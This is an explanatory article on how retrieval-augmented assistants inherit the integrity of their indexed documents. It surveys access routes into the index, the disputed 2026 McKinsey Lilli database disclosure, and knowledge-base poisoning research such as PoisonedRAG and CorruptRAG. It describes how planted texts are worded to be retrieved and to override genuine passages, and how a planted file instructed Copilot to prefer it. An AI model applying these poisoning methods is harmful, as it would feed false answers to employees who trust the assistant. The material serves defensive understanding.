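# How the answers of RAG assistants depend on the integrity of every indexed document

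## What a RAG assistant is and why its answers inherit the integrity of its documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search program fetches, at the time of asking, from a store of documents called the knowledge base. Without a knowledge base, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists the familiar shortcomings: training data stop at some date and leave gaps in specialised fields, and models sometimes make things up. With RAG, a hospital or an ordinary employer can have a model answer from its own documents without retraining the model.

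Updating such an assistant is easy, since a change to a document changes the answers that draw on it. Attackers can exploit this too. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, traces the new risks to a store that software can search, update and quote directly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. An employee who mistypes a figure in a policy page can also make the assistant's answers wrong without touching either.

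### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a company of 300 people has 2,000 documents, including a staff handbook, price lists, a wiki and old announcements. Before anyone asks a question, an ingestion program collects these files, extracts the text and cuts it into chunks of a paragraph or two, perhaps 15,000 in all. A small neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The program saves the chunks, the embeddings and some metadata (file name, date) in the index. The assistant answers from this indexed copy, so an edit to the original file affects the answers only after ingestion runs again. Anyone who can write to the index can also change the answers without changing the original file.

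Suppose an employee now asks, "What may I spend on a hotel in Lisbon?" The encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the retriever scores how close it is to the chunks in the index. The travel policy scores 0.83, a wiki page of tips for Lisbon 0.79, an announcement from the finance department 0.74 and an expenses FAQ 0.71. With top-k retrieval and k = 3, the retriever selects the first three and leaves out the FAQ. The software pastes the selected chunks into a prompt, below a standing instruction to answer from the context supplied, and adds the question. The model answers that the limit is 140 euros a night, the figure in the travel policy.

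Zou and colleagues give the notation that most of the research uses, here with a small q for the question. The knowledge base is a set of texts, D = {T₁, …, T_d}. One encoder, f_Q, handles questions and another, f_T, handles texts, though the two may be the same. The score of a text is

S(q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(q), f_T(Tᵢ)),

where Sim is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings or their dot product. E(q; D) stands for the k texts with the highest scores, and the answer is

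LLM(q, E(q; D)).

The knowledge base appears in that last expression at one place only, inside E(q; D).

### Integrity, and what it leaves out

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost without authority or by accident. It treats the correctness of the information and the trustworthiness of its source as separate properties. If the personnel department published the wrong hotel limit and nobody has touched the page since, the page's integrity is intact, but the assistant's answer is wrong. Correcting the figure without permission would make the page true and break its integrity. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, similarly notes that calling somebody a person of integrity means expecting them to behave consistently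 by some standard, and implies nothing about how good that standard is.

Security writing usually discusses integrity alongside confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with the right to see data can see them. Availability, in the definition listed by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, means that authorized users can access something on demand. A leaked salary table is a failure of confidentiality and a crashed index is a failure of availability, but in both cases the remaining answers may still be sound.

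Xu and colleagues apply "integrity" to the system's output as well as to the stored text. In their usage, an integrity attack makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. Such an attack can succeed even when every change to the stored text was within the editor's access rights. For example, on a wiki that every employee may edit, a saboteur can change a page and so put his own content into the assistant's answer. The company therefore cannot define an authorised change by access rights alone. It also has to decide how a page may change, for instance only after a second person has read the new version.

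A change can be an addition or an in-place edit. An addition leaves every existing document unchanged and enlarges D to D ∪ Γ, where Γ is the set of new texts. Zou and colleagues study this case. An in-place edit replaces a document T with an altered version T′. In the hotel example, a new page with the figure 410 has to outrank established pages to get into the prompt, where it will often appear alongside the real policy and its figure of 140. Changing 140 to 410 in the policy itself keeps the policy's title, file path and reputation, probably barely changes its embedding, and also removes the correct figure.

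### The dependence argument

If the model stays the same and, for simplicity, each document is a single chunk, replacing document T with T′ can affect only the questions that retrieve T before the change or T′ after it. For any other question, the retriever returns the same k texts, so the prompt is identical and the answer can differ only through the randomness with which models choose words. Zou and colleagues rely on this when they make retrieval a condition of their attack, since a planted text outside the top k cannot influence the answer. If a question retrieves T′, the altered text is in the prompt. If it used to retrieve T but does not retrieve T′, the next text in the ranking takes T's place, and the edit can do harm because the answer loses whatever T contributed.

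R(T) is never empty in the simplest set-up, where one encoder handles both questions and documents and the score is the cosine. A question that repeats the document word for word then scores 1, the maximum, so the retriever returns the document unless at least k others tie with it. Separate encoders or dot products remove this guarantee, but retrievers still generally return documents that closely match the question, as they are designed to.

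Nobody can list R(T) in advance, because people phrase questions as they please. The assistant may retrieve the hotel page when someone asks about daily allowances or whether a contractor can claim for a guest house. R(T) also depends on which other documents are in the index. If a colleague deletes the Lisbon page, the expenses FAQ moves into third place and starts to shape answers it didn't affect the day before, even though nobody has opened it. An administrator who protects only "the documents that matter" therefore has to guess which ones those are, and the set can change when someone edits a different document.

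Attackers have the same difficulty and have found ways to work with it. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 aim at unknown future questions or at records that the attacker discovers by probing, against 2 of the 56 defence papers. (The attack figure includes attempts to extract private text, so it overstates the interest in false answers.)

The last premise is that the ordinary design puts all the chunks into the prompt as one block of context under one instruction, and nothing marks the travel policy as an approved text or the Lisbon page as one colleague's notes. Security designs that do label data can still label too much of it as trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a design that attaches integrity labels to everything a model reads, and its example of trusted data is search results from a corporate database,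 as opposed to the public web. Such a label would mark one altered page as trusted along with the other 1,999.

An edit to an unprotected document can therefore change any answer for which the retriever returns that document, so it isn't safe to assume that any document is too unimportant to protect. Whether a particular edit does change an answer depends on the model and the other passages in the prompt, and we can't infer from this argument how often this happens.

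### Biba's low-water-mark rule

This reasoning predates language models. In the 1970s, most work on secure military computers aimed to prevent leaks of secret information, but Biba's report focused on keeping out bad data. It distinguishes direct threats, such as overwriting a protected file, from indirect ones, in which a program takes in data that somebody has already corrupted. Biba compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison hidden in food. A false passage in a knowledge base is an indirect threat because it can affect the assistant's answers without anyone breaking into the assistant.

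Biba gave every active program (a subject, s) and every passive file (an object, o) an integrity level from an ordered scale. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to the lower of the two levels. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois write the rule as

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o)),

where i′(s) is the program's level after reading. A program may modify a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's own current level. From these two rules Biba proved that when information passes from one file to another through any chain of reads and writes, the last file's level is no higher than the first's. The proof takes a few lines. Once a program has read the first file, its level is at most that file's. It can then write only at or below that level, the next program to read the result drops at least as far, and so on down the chain.

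The assistant's case is one link of such a chain. The process that answers the hotel question starts at the level of its instructions and the user's question, both of which we may take as trusted, reads three chunks and writes an answer:

i(answer) ≤ min { i(T) : T in E(q; D) }.

If only the personnel department can edit the travel policy but anyone can edit the Lisbon page, the answer is only as trustworthy as the Lisbon page, even though the figure of 140 euros came from the policy.

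Researchers who work on AI agents, programs in which a language model also operates tools, have taken up the rule again almost unchanged. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives text derived from other text the lowest authority of its inputs and cites Biba's policy as the origin. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) describe a system that appends a medical file from an outside database to a user's own clinical notes, which makes the merged file untrusted. *SPA* (2026) treats a summary of a low-integrity email as low-integrity too, so that nobody can make hostile text count as trusted by having a model rewrite it.

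Costa and colleagues also describe a label that would suit a company better than "high" and "low". It is the set of people who could have written the text, and a text that combines two others gets the union of their sets. If four people can edit the travel policy, a dozen can edit the finance announcement and all 300 can edit the Lisbon page, the answer has 300 possible authors.

This worst-case treatment applies even when the figure plainly came from one chunk, because showing where a figure came from is hard in general. *Kairos* (2026) describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labelling a response by everything in its context is sound but may be overly conservative. They point to work by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates it again from those alone, which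 can give the answer a better label.

Read strictly, the rule also covers chunks that never reach the prompt. MITRE counts as observation any test of information that puts the observer into one state rather than another, and the retriever tests every chunk that it scores. On that reading, an answer is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy document scored for it, which in a small index may mean every document. That seems too strict to be useful, since one open wiki page would lower every answer to its level. Scoring does affect answers, though, because an edit to the low-ranked FAQ could move it into third place and push the finance announcement out. Designers disagree about whether to control this kind of influence. Costa and colleagues, in their analysis of secrecy, control direct flows of data but allow influence through the choice of steps, because blocking both would be too restrictive.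 *SPA* does restrict actions whose execution depends on low-integrity data.

Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program's level can only fall, so the program can lock itself out of files it needs until it is restarted. A variant that lowers the level of files instead of programs ends with everything at the lowest level. An assistant that starts afresh with each question avoids the first problem, but it runs into the second if it saves derived text, such as summaries or cached answers, back into the index. Biba also sketched an audit version, which blocks nothing and records for each file the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. This version is probably the closest fit to a RAG assistant whose owners want to label answers without withholding them.

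Another of his policies, the ring policy, describes ordinary RAG assistants fairly well. It lets a program read data of any integrity level without lowering its own. Purdue University's *Integrity Models*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the policy trusts the program to process low-level inputs correctly. MITRE added the condition that somebody must verify that the program does so. Developers of RAG assistants extend the same trust to language models that nobody has verified in that sense, and experiments are needed to determine whether the models deserve it.

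Results from agent research need care here because agent designers mostly worry about actions. With suitable policies, the system of Costa and colleagues stopped every prompt-injection attack (an instruction hidden in data) in the benchmark they used. But they treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check labels just before the model calls a tool, so a reply with a false hotel limit would pass. They note that a designer can move the check. Wu and colleagues likewise consider only whether a text carries malicious instructions, not whether it is correct. *SPA* comes closer to what a RAG assistant needs, since it also checks items before it displays them.

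### What could weaken the claim

Many documents may never reach a prompt. A question that repeated a document word for word would retrieve it, but nobody asks that, and a canteen menu from 2011 may not rank in the top three for anything employees want to know. This protects answers fairly well against accidental errors in such documents, but much less against deliberate changes, because anyone who can edit the menu can also rewrite it to match questions employees do ask, such as questions about hotels.

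When several sources agree, the low-water-mark rule looks too pessimistic. If three pages give 140 euros and one gives 410, a model or a reader has some reason to go with the three. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) allows the trust in a stored text to rise when at least two independent parties corroborate it. The parties must be independent by construction, through separate authenticated channels or separate administrative domains, because otherwise one person could supply all the corroboration. Three wiki pages copied from the same policy do not meet this requirement, and many facts about a company have only one authoritative page.

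The model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, may lead it to disregard a false document. For example, a page that misstates the capital of Portugal contradicts a great deal of training text, so the model may disregard it. But no training text gives the hotel spending limit at a firm with 300 employees, so the model has no knowledge that would contradict a wrong figure. Companies install RAG largely to answer questions about such internal details, so we should expect this protection to be weakest where they use the assistant most.

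Xu and colleagues list as an advantage of RAG that it can make answers traceable to their source. An employee who doubts the figure can open the travel policy and see whether the model misread it. But if somebody has edited the page, the employee will find 410 there too, and only a person who remembers the old limit or can see an earlier version will notice the change.

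## Who can change the documents: routes into the index and the 2026 McKinsey case

Far more people can usually change an assistant's original documents than can write to its index directly. For example, Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs. According to *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, the chatbot's ingestion program collects official manuals and a company blog, but also user-contributed code, GitHub bug reports and threads from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and strangers write much of this material. Trail of Bits regards that as a feature developers want, because people build such assistants to search web sites, comments and uploads.

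The routes below start with those that need the least access. Later routes need access that is harder to get, but changes made through them get no stricter review.

### Public pages and wikis

Editing a public wiki or posting in a forum requires at most a free account. Volunteers or moderators usually review changes after they appear, and a wiki keeps every earlier version along with the account that saved it. This works well enough for people who read the page, but it protects an assistant less well because ingestion may copy the page before anyone has reviewed the change.

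Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how much this timing matters on Wikipedia. Developers who train language models mostly take Wikipedia's text from snapshots, complete copies that the site's operator publishes on a regular schedule. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit that article shortly before. Even if a volunteer reverts the edit ten minutes later, the snapshot still has the false version. Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots and how quickly volunteers had reverted earlier edits to calculate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the documents, an estimate they consider conservative.

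That figure concerns training data and doesn't directly apply to a company that crawls a few hundred pages for its assistant. The company's crawl schedule is probably not public, and a later crawl may replace the bad copy. But Trail of Bits points out that many RAG applications use far smaller collections than those in that research, which makes attacking them cheaper.

Trail of Bits found that Ask Astro never removed a text from its index after somebody deleted it at the source, so a later crawl would not have helped. An attacker who knew the schedule could post a whole discussion from several fake accounts just before an ingestion run and delete it just after. The forum's moderators would then find nothing to remove, and the text would stay in the index until someone happened to notice it in the database. Trail of Bits rated this flaw as high severity. The software did skip Stack Overflow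 answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise it treated forum comments the same as the official manual. The auditors partly excuse this because Ask Astro is a teaching example, and most organisations would need to add moderation before using it in production. But they also expected many developers to start from its design.

A comment could even pass for an official one. Ask Astro's ingestion program joined each bug report and its comments into a single document, with the writers' names included as ordinary text. A commenter could therefore imitate the layout and add a fake thread attributed to a member of the company's staff. A rule that ranked staff statements above other people's would then have favoured the forger. The project has since fixed this bug. Trail of Bits rated it as low severity, perhaps because the forged comment was public and somebody might notice it.

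### Shared drives, tickets and uploads

Anyone with an ordinary employee account can add files to a company's shared drive and often edit colleagues' files. Normally nobody reads a change before it is ingested. Most drive software keeps earlier versions and records which account saved each one, so anyone who checks has a fairly good record of the changes. A file uploaded from a laptop has a shorter record, often only the uploader's account and the date, because its earlier history stays on the laptop.

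RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried this route in *ConfusedPilot*, a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's files and messages. They put a document with false business information into a shared store, together with text telling the assistant to prefer it to other documents. Copilot then gave the false information even though the correct document was still there. The person planting the file needed only ordinary permission to share it, and the employee asking the question needed permission to read it. The researchers also found that Copilot could draw on a document for a while after it was deleted, which they attribute to caching. Microsoft may have changed Copilot since the study.

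Customers can write to some of these stores too. If an assistant for support staff indexes old tickets, a customer's mistaken account of the refund rule is indexed alongside the rule itself. The ticket system records who wrote each message and when, but the employee who closes the ticket wants to know whether the customer still has a problem and has no particular reason to correct every sentence in the thread.

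### Insiders and stolen accounts

An insider doesn't need new access. The personnel officer who maintains the travel policy can change 140 to 410, and unless the company requires a second reader, nobody reviews the edit. The version history will show the officer's name, but it will also do so if a thief used the officer's password, so an investigator needs login records from another system to tell the two cases apart.

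A stolen key can give a thief a program's access rights, which are often wider than a person's. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool for AI developers. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. Its staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. About five months later, an attacker used the key to obtain an access token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then distributed a version of the tool that contained malware. It was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads.

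The attacker was trying to steal passwords, and no RAG assistant was involved. However, software projects often keep their documentation in the same repositories as their code, and Ask Astro's ingestion program reads documentation from two such repositories. An attacker with a similar token could edit a manual that an assistant treats as official. Two hours would be long enough for the edit to reach the index if an ingestion run happened in that time.

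### Connectors and third-party data

A connector is a program that copies documents from another service into the index on a schedule. Anyone who can edit the records in that service can change what the connector imports. The company typically reviews the supplier once, when it signs the contract, and rarely checks individual records afterwards. The company's log may show only when an import ran and how many records it fetched. If a history of who changed them exists, the supplier has it.

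Trail of Bits borrows the term "split-view poisoning" from Carlini and colleagues to describe changes to a web resource after a system's designer has chosen it. Carlini and colleagues studied large image collections that consist only of links and captions. Some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different content from the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in one collection. An administrator who approved a supplier's site last year similarly relies on whoever owns the domain today.

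Connectors can also damage text that was intact at its source, even without an attacker. Ask Astro had a cleaning step meant to remove standard phrases from bug reports, but it could delete everything between the first and last appearance of certain phrases. Trail of Bits describes how a commenter could exploit this to hide the thread above. Two honest comments that each contained the standard text could have had the same effect. The page history would not show the loss, because the original thread would still be complete.

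### Direct access to the database or vector store

Direct access to the index requires a database account or a flaw in an application that has one. An administrator may have a good reason to use it, such as repairing a failed import. Nobody normally reviews changes made this way, because they bypass the ingestion program and the documents' version history. Only the database's audit log can record them, and only if someone has enabled it.

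If someone has edited only the stored chunk of the travel policy, an employee who doubts the answer and opens the page will still find 140 there, and may well conclude that the model misread it. The chunk also keeps its old embedding unless the editor recomputes it, so the retriever goes on returning it for the same questions. (An attacker could do the reverse and alter the embeddings while the text stays intact.)

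Some flaws in database software let an attacker read documents but not change them. Trail of Bits found one in the program Ask Astro uses to query its vector database. The interface behind that program could only read, so at worst an attacker could have seen private documents stored in the same place.

### The Lilli disclosure

In March 2026 a security start-up claimed to have obtained write access to the database behind Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey launched for its staff in 2023. Jacky Wright, then the firm's technology chief, described Lilli's design to the technology news site The Stack in early 2025. McKinsey had processed all of its knowledge into vector stores, which Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword. A second program re-ranked the results, a filter checked their relevance, and the model wrote an answer that cited the source documents.

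Nearly everything written about the case comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its AI agent started with no login and no inside knowledge. The agent found the technical documentation for Lilli's interface open on the internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which the software accepts requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of these passed part of each request into a database command without proper checks, a well-known flaw called SQL injection. CodeWall writes that within two hours the agent had "full read and write access to the entire production database".

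CodeWall's inventory lists 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. It also lists 95 configurations, which contain model settings and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model). CodeWall describes the inventory's 3.68 million document chunks as the entire knowledge base.

By CodeWall's account, the agent found the flaw on 28 February and CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey acknowledged the email, closed the open endpoints, took the system's development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published on 9 March. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* cites a person close to McKinsey who puts the first alert at the end of February. Nobody seems to have explained this small discrepancy. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder and only employee, told The Stack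 that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post and agreed on the publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to gross errors, but we have only Price's word for this and do not know what the team changed.

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, McKinsey confirms a vulnerability and says the fix took hours. It also says an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or client confidential information. McKinsey does not address whether the flaw allowed writing, or whether anyone had changed a prompt or a document. For a RAG assistant, access to client data and changes to documents are separate matters, since a person can alter a market study without seeing any client's data.

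| Point | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Lilli had a serious vulnerability | CodeWall reported it and McKinsey confirmed it | Both sides agree |
| The agent could read the listed data | CodeWall's counts, without published proof | Claimed; extent disputed |
| The agent could write to the production database | CodeWall's account, without a published test | Claimed |
| An attacker could have rewritten the system prompts | CodeWall argues this from the write access | Inferred |
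| An attacker could have rewritten the chunks | CodeWall calls the chunks readable and does not discuss rewriting them | Not shown |
| Somebody did alter a prompt or a chunk | No report of it | No evidence |

### Could anyone have rewritten the chunks?

CodeWall lists the 3.68 million chunks under "Beyond the Database", among the things the agent found after moving on from the injection flaw, and says they were in a database that anyone could read. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* likewise reports that the agent located the knowledge base "through other methods". CodeWall discusses only the system prompts as something an attacker might rewrite, and it places them in the same database as the injection flaw.

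Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, goes further, listing the chunks among the contents of the production database and RAG content among the things the injected commands could write to. He may be right, since "the entire production database" could well include the chunks, but the only evidence he gives is CodeWall's post. None of these accounts shows that any chunk was writable.

The evidence that the prompts could be changed is only slightly better. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the business school, describes the 95 prompts as "fully writeable", but this has not been established. CodeWall claims write access, and the vulnerable endpoint stored users' searches, so the account behind it must have been able to write something. Whether it could also write to the table of prompts depends on how McKinsey had set that account's permissions. A test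 edit would have settled the question, but there was good reason not to make one, because it would have meant tampering with someone else's live system. CodeWall describes its testing as verification-only, and Choda notes that CodeWall does not claim to have altered any prompt.

A changed system prompt can affect every answer that uses it, while a changed chunk affects only answers to questions that retrieve it. But an altered chunk would be much harder to find by inspection. A careful administrator could read 95 configurations in a few days. Reading 3.68 million chunks at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 30 working years.

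### What the critics accept and dispute

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, finds the attack plausible and takes McKinsey's quick fix as support for it, but criticises CodeWall's evidence. CodeWall published no screenshots, data hashes or copies of the requests it sent, so readers can't tell whether 46.5 million is a count of messages retrieved or of rows the agent inferred were there. CodeWall also blurs the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took away. On that reading, CodeWall's post and McKinsey's statement could both be true. The person close to the firm also told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately from their names and were "never at risk".

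Kiledjian also doubts that CodeWall has shown enough detail to support its claim of full access within two hours, because this kind of extraction tends to be slow. He thinks nine days from discovery to publication is too short for a complete forensic review, which would have to establish that nobody else had exploited the flaw earlier. This objection applies to McKinsey's assurance as much as to CodeWall's conduct, because McKinsey had already given the forensic finding to *The Register* by 9 March, and by CodeWall's account Lilli had been in production for over two years.

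CodeWall says that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", which Kiledjian calls too absolute. Detecting the change depends on whether the company logs database commands, keeps versions of its configurations and watches for unusual behaviour. Mature organisations may do all three, but outsiders don't know which of them McKinsey did. Detecting a changed chunk depends on the same measures, but a company can keep version histories of its documents without keeping any for the indexed copies.

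Several commentators object to calling this an AI hack. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that missing logins and unsafe database commands are ordinary application-security failures, and Kiledjian agrees. Nobody tricked the model, and the objection seems correct. If so, protecting an assistant's documents is not enough to protect the assistant. As D'Angelo points out, a person who can write to a database that holds prompts and retrieval settings can change the assistant's behaviour without touching its code, and an edit to metadata can change what it retrieves. The flaw CodeWall describes was in a feature for saving searches, which a company reviewing who may edit its documents would have had no reason to examine.

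The volume of coverage adds little support to CodeWall's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the hack as alleged and lists one report, CodeWall's own. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that the hack also serves as advertising for CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing. D'Angelo's company, Promptfoo, sells security products too. In a review from late September 2026, Choda found no report that anyone other than CodeWall had exploited the flaw.

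### BCG and Bain

CodeWall followed with reports on McKinsey's two main rivals. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, published on 31 March, describes an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran database commands for anyone who sent them, under an account with full write privileges. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have silently altered pay data or the data behind advice on mergers, but does not report altering any. BCG fixed the problem by 14 March, two days after CodeWall's first message, and declined to comment for the post. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says BCG maintains that it fixed the problem within hours and that the warehouse was isolated and held anonymised, public data. BCG's account is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's description of commercially licensed datasets and the real names of BCG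 employees.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, published on 13 April, reports that its agent found a service account's login details in a website's public code and then used another flaw to gain read and write access across 11 databases. The platform, Pyxis, includes a chatbot that helps users analyse consumer purchases, so changing rows in the databases could in principle have changed its answers. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any rows here either. According to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, Bain brought in outside specialists, resolved the issue quickly and disputes CodeWall's description of the platform and the size of the problem. Rankiteo adds that, according to Bain, Pyxis runs separately from the company's core client systems and stores no proprietary data.

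## How an added document gets retrieved and changes a targeted answer

A false page added to a company's knowledge base changes an answer only if the retriever selects it when an employee asks the relevant question and the model then answers from it, even though other passages may contradict it. Zou and colleagues designed their 2024 attack, PoisonedRAG, to meet both conditions, and several later papers on knowledge-base poisoning start from the same two.

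### The objective and the two conditions

In PoisonedRAG the attacker picks M questions, q₁ to q_M, and a false answer rᵢ for each question qᵢ. The attacker then looks for the set of new texts, Γ, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝕀[ LLM(qᵢ, E(qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = rᵢ ],

where the sum runs over the M questions. Γ holds N texts for each question, and E(qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is again the set of k retrieved texts, now from the enlarged knowledge base. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The attacker controls only Γ. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the existing documents or query the model, and in their "black-box" setting the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

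The first requirement, called the retrieval condition, is that the planted text ranks in the top k. To meet it, the text has to score higher than the k-th best of the other texts. In the hotel example, where k = 3 and the third passage scored 0.74, a new page that scores 0.75 replaces the finance announcement in the prompt.

The second is the generation condition, which a planted text meets if the model gives the false answer when that text is the only passage in the prompt. Zou and colleagues, who define the condition this way, reason that such a text is also more likely to work alongside other passages.

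They describe both conditions as necessary, but only the first is, because they define the second too strictly. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) describes a planted passage that works only in combination with legitimate evidence. For example, a planted note that the travel policy's limits cover two nights doesn't answer the hotel question by itself, but combined with the genuine figure of 140 euros, it yields a false limit of 70 euros a night.

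For a single planted text, the two conditions multiply. If the model would never give the false answer without that text, then

success rate = Pr(text in top k) × Pr(false answer, given text in top k).

A low success rate can come from poor retrieval or from the model relying on the other passages, and these problems need different remedies.

### The 2024 experiment

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard collections of questions, each with its own knowledge base. The one for Natural Questions, drawn from Wikipedia, held 2,681,468 texts. They took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever selected five passages (k = 5), and PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote the answers. In the black-box setting, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions,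 99% from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and 91% from MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The rates were similar when GPT-4 wrote the answers, at 92% to 97%.

Their comparison attacks show why both conditions matter. One attack planted texts that matched the questions almost perfectly but made no claim. These texts filled all five places in the prompt, but the false answer appeared only 3% of the time. Another attack planted false statements that were not worded to match the questions. On Natural Questions, these statements filled 48% of the places, and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions.

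On HotpotQA, however, false statements that weren't tailored to the question filled 99% of the retrieved places and produced the targeted answer every time, so being about the right subject was enough. This matters for accidental errors too, because an employee who writes an honest but mistaken page about hotel limits doesn't tailor it to a question either. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiment planted five false texts that agreed with one another. The closest equivalent in a company would be several versions of an outdated policy left in different folders.

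The 97% rate comes from a setup in which the attackers planted five texts and the retriever selected five passages, so on average 96% of the passages in the prompt were false and the model seldom had a correct one to use. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages (k) to 50, only about a tenth of them were planted, and the rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for such a small share of planted passages.

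The assistant retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and none of its answers to them changed as a result. An administrator who tests the assistant with routine questions would probably see its usual accuracy and miss the attack.

### Why a large knowledge base gives little protection

Five planted texts among 2.68 million, or about two in a million, can matter because retrieval goes by similarity. A planted text competes only with the few passages that rank highest for the question. If the company adds 100,000 old canteen menus to its index, the third-best score for the Lisbon question stays at 0.74. That score rises only when the company adds documents that are close to the question.

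In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the top five passages an untampered system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. So the last places in the prompt often go to passages that are only on a related subject, and a planted text can displace those fairly easily.

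Zou and colleagues repeated their experiment on a knowledge base of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times the size of the first. The success rate on Natural Questions was 95%, compared with 97% in the first experiment. Since they again planted five texts for the five places in the prompt, this mainly confirms that a larger knowledge base doesn't keep such texts out.

A later test with one planted text per question found more dilution. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack on knowledge bases of 100,000 to 21 million passages. From the smallest to the largest, the share of questions for which the planted text reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Making the knowledge base 210 times as large therefore prevented a little under a third of the successes. The paper calls this a partial natural defence that isn't sufficient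 alone, which seems fair.

Success fell further than retrieval did, and *SilentRetrieval* attributes this to legitimate passages, which may weaken the planted text's influence even when the retriever selects it. There may be a simpler contribution as well. The model in these tests read five passages, whereas the retrieval figure counts the top ten. A planted text that slips from fourth place to eighth still counts as retrieved but no longer reaches the model. (The largest knowledge bases were also samples built for the purpose, tested on 1,500 questions.)

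Dilution affects some attacks more than others. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes another single-text attack and compares it with an earlier one on knowledge bases of 1,000 to 100,000 passages. The newer attack's success varied less with knowledge base size, although each data point comes from a single run of 100 questions.

The content of a knowledge base may matter more than its size. In tests by Zou and colleagues, unfitted false statements succeeded for 100% of the questions on one collection and 57% on another that was less than twice as large. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that success depends partly on how well a planted text blends into the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject domain of the documents as the main security variable, on the grounds that earlier studies tested several datasets without measuring how the domain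 affects detection. A company can't assume that a success rate measured on Wikipedia applies to its own price lists. If only one genuine page covers a subject, a planted page on that subject faces very little competition, however many other documents the company has.

### One planted text instead of five

Planting five texts per question takes effort and gives an administrator more to notice, so Zhang and colleagues planted only one text per question. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the planted text mentions both the correct and the false answer and presents the correct one as out of date. The design otherwise follows the 2024 experiment, with 100 short-answer factual questions from each of the same three collections, k = 5, and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of the questions, while PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text,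 succeeded for 52% to 83%.

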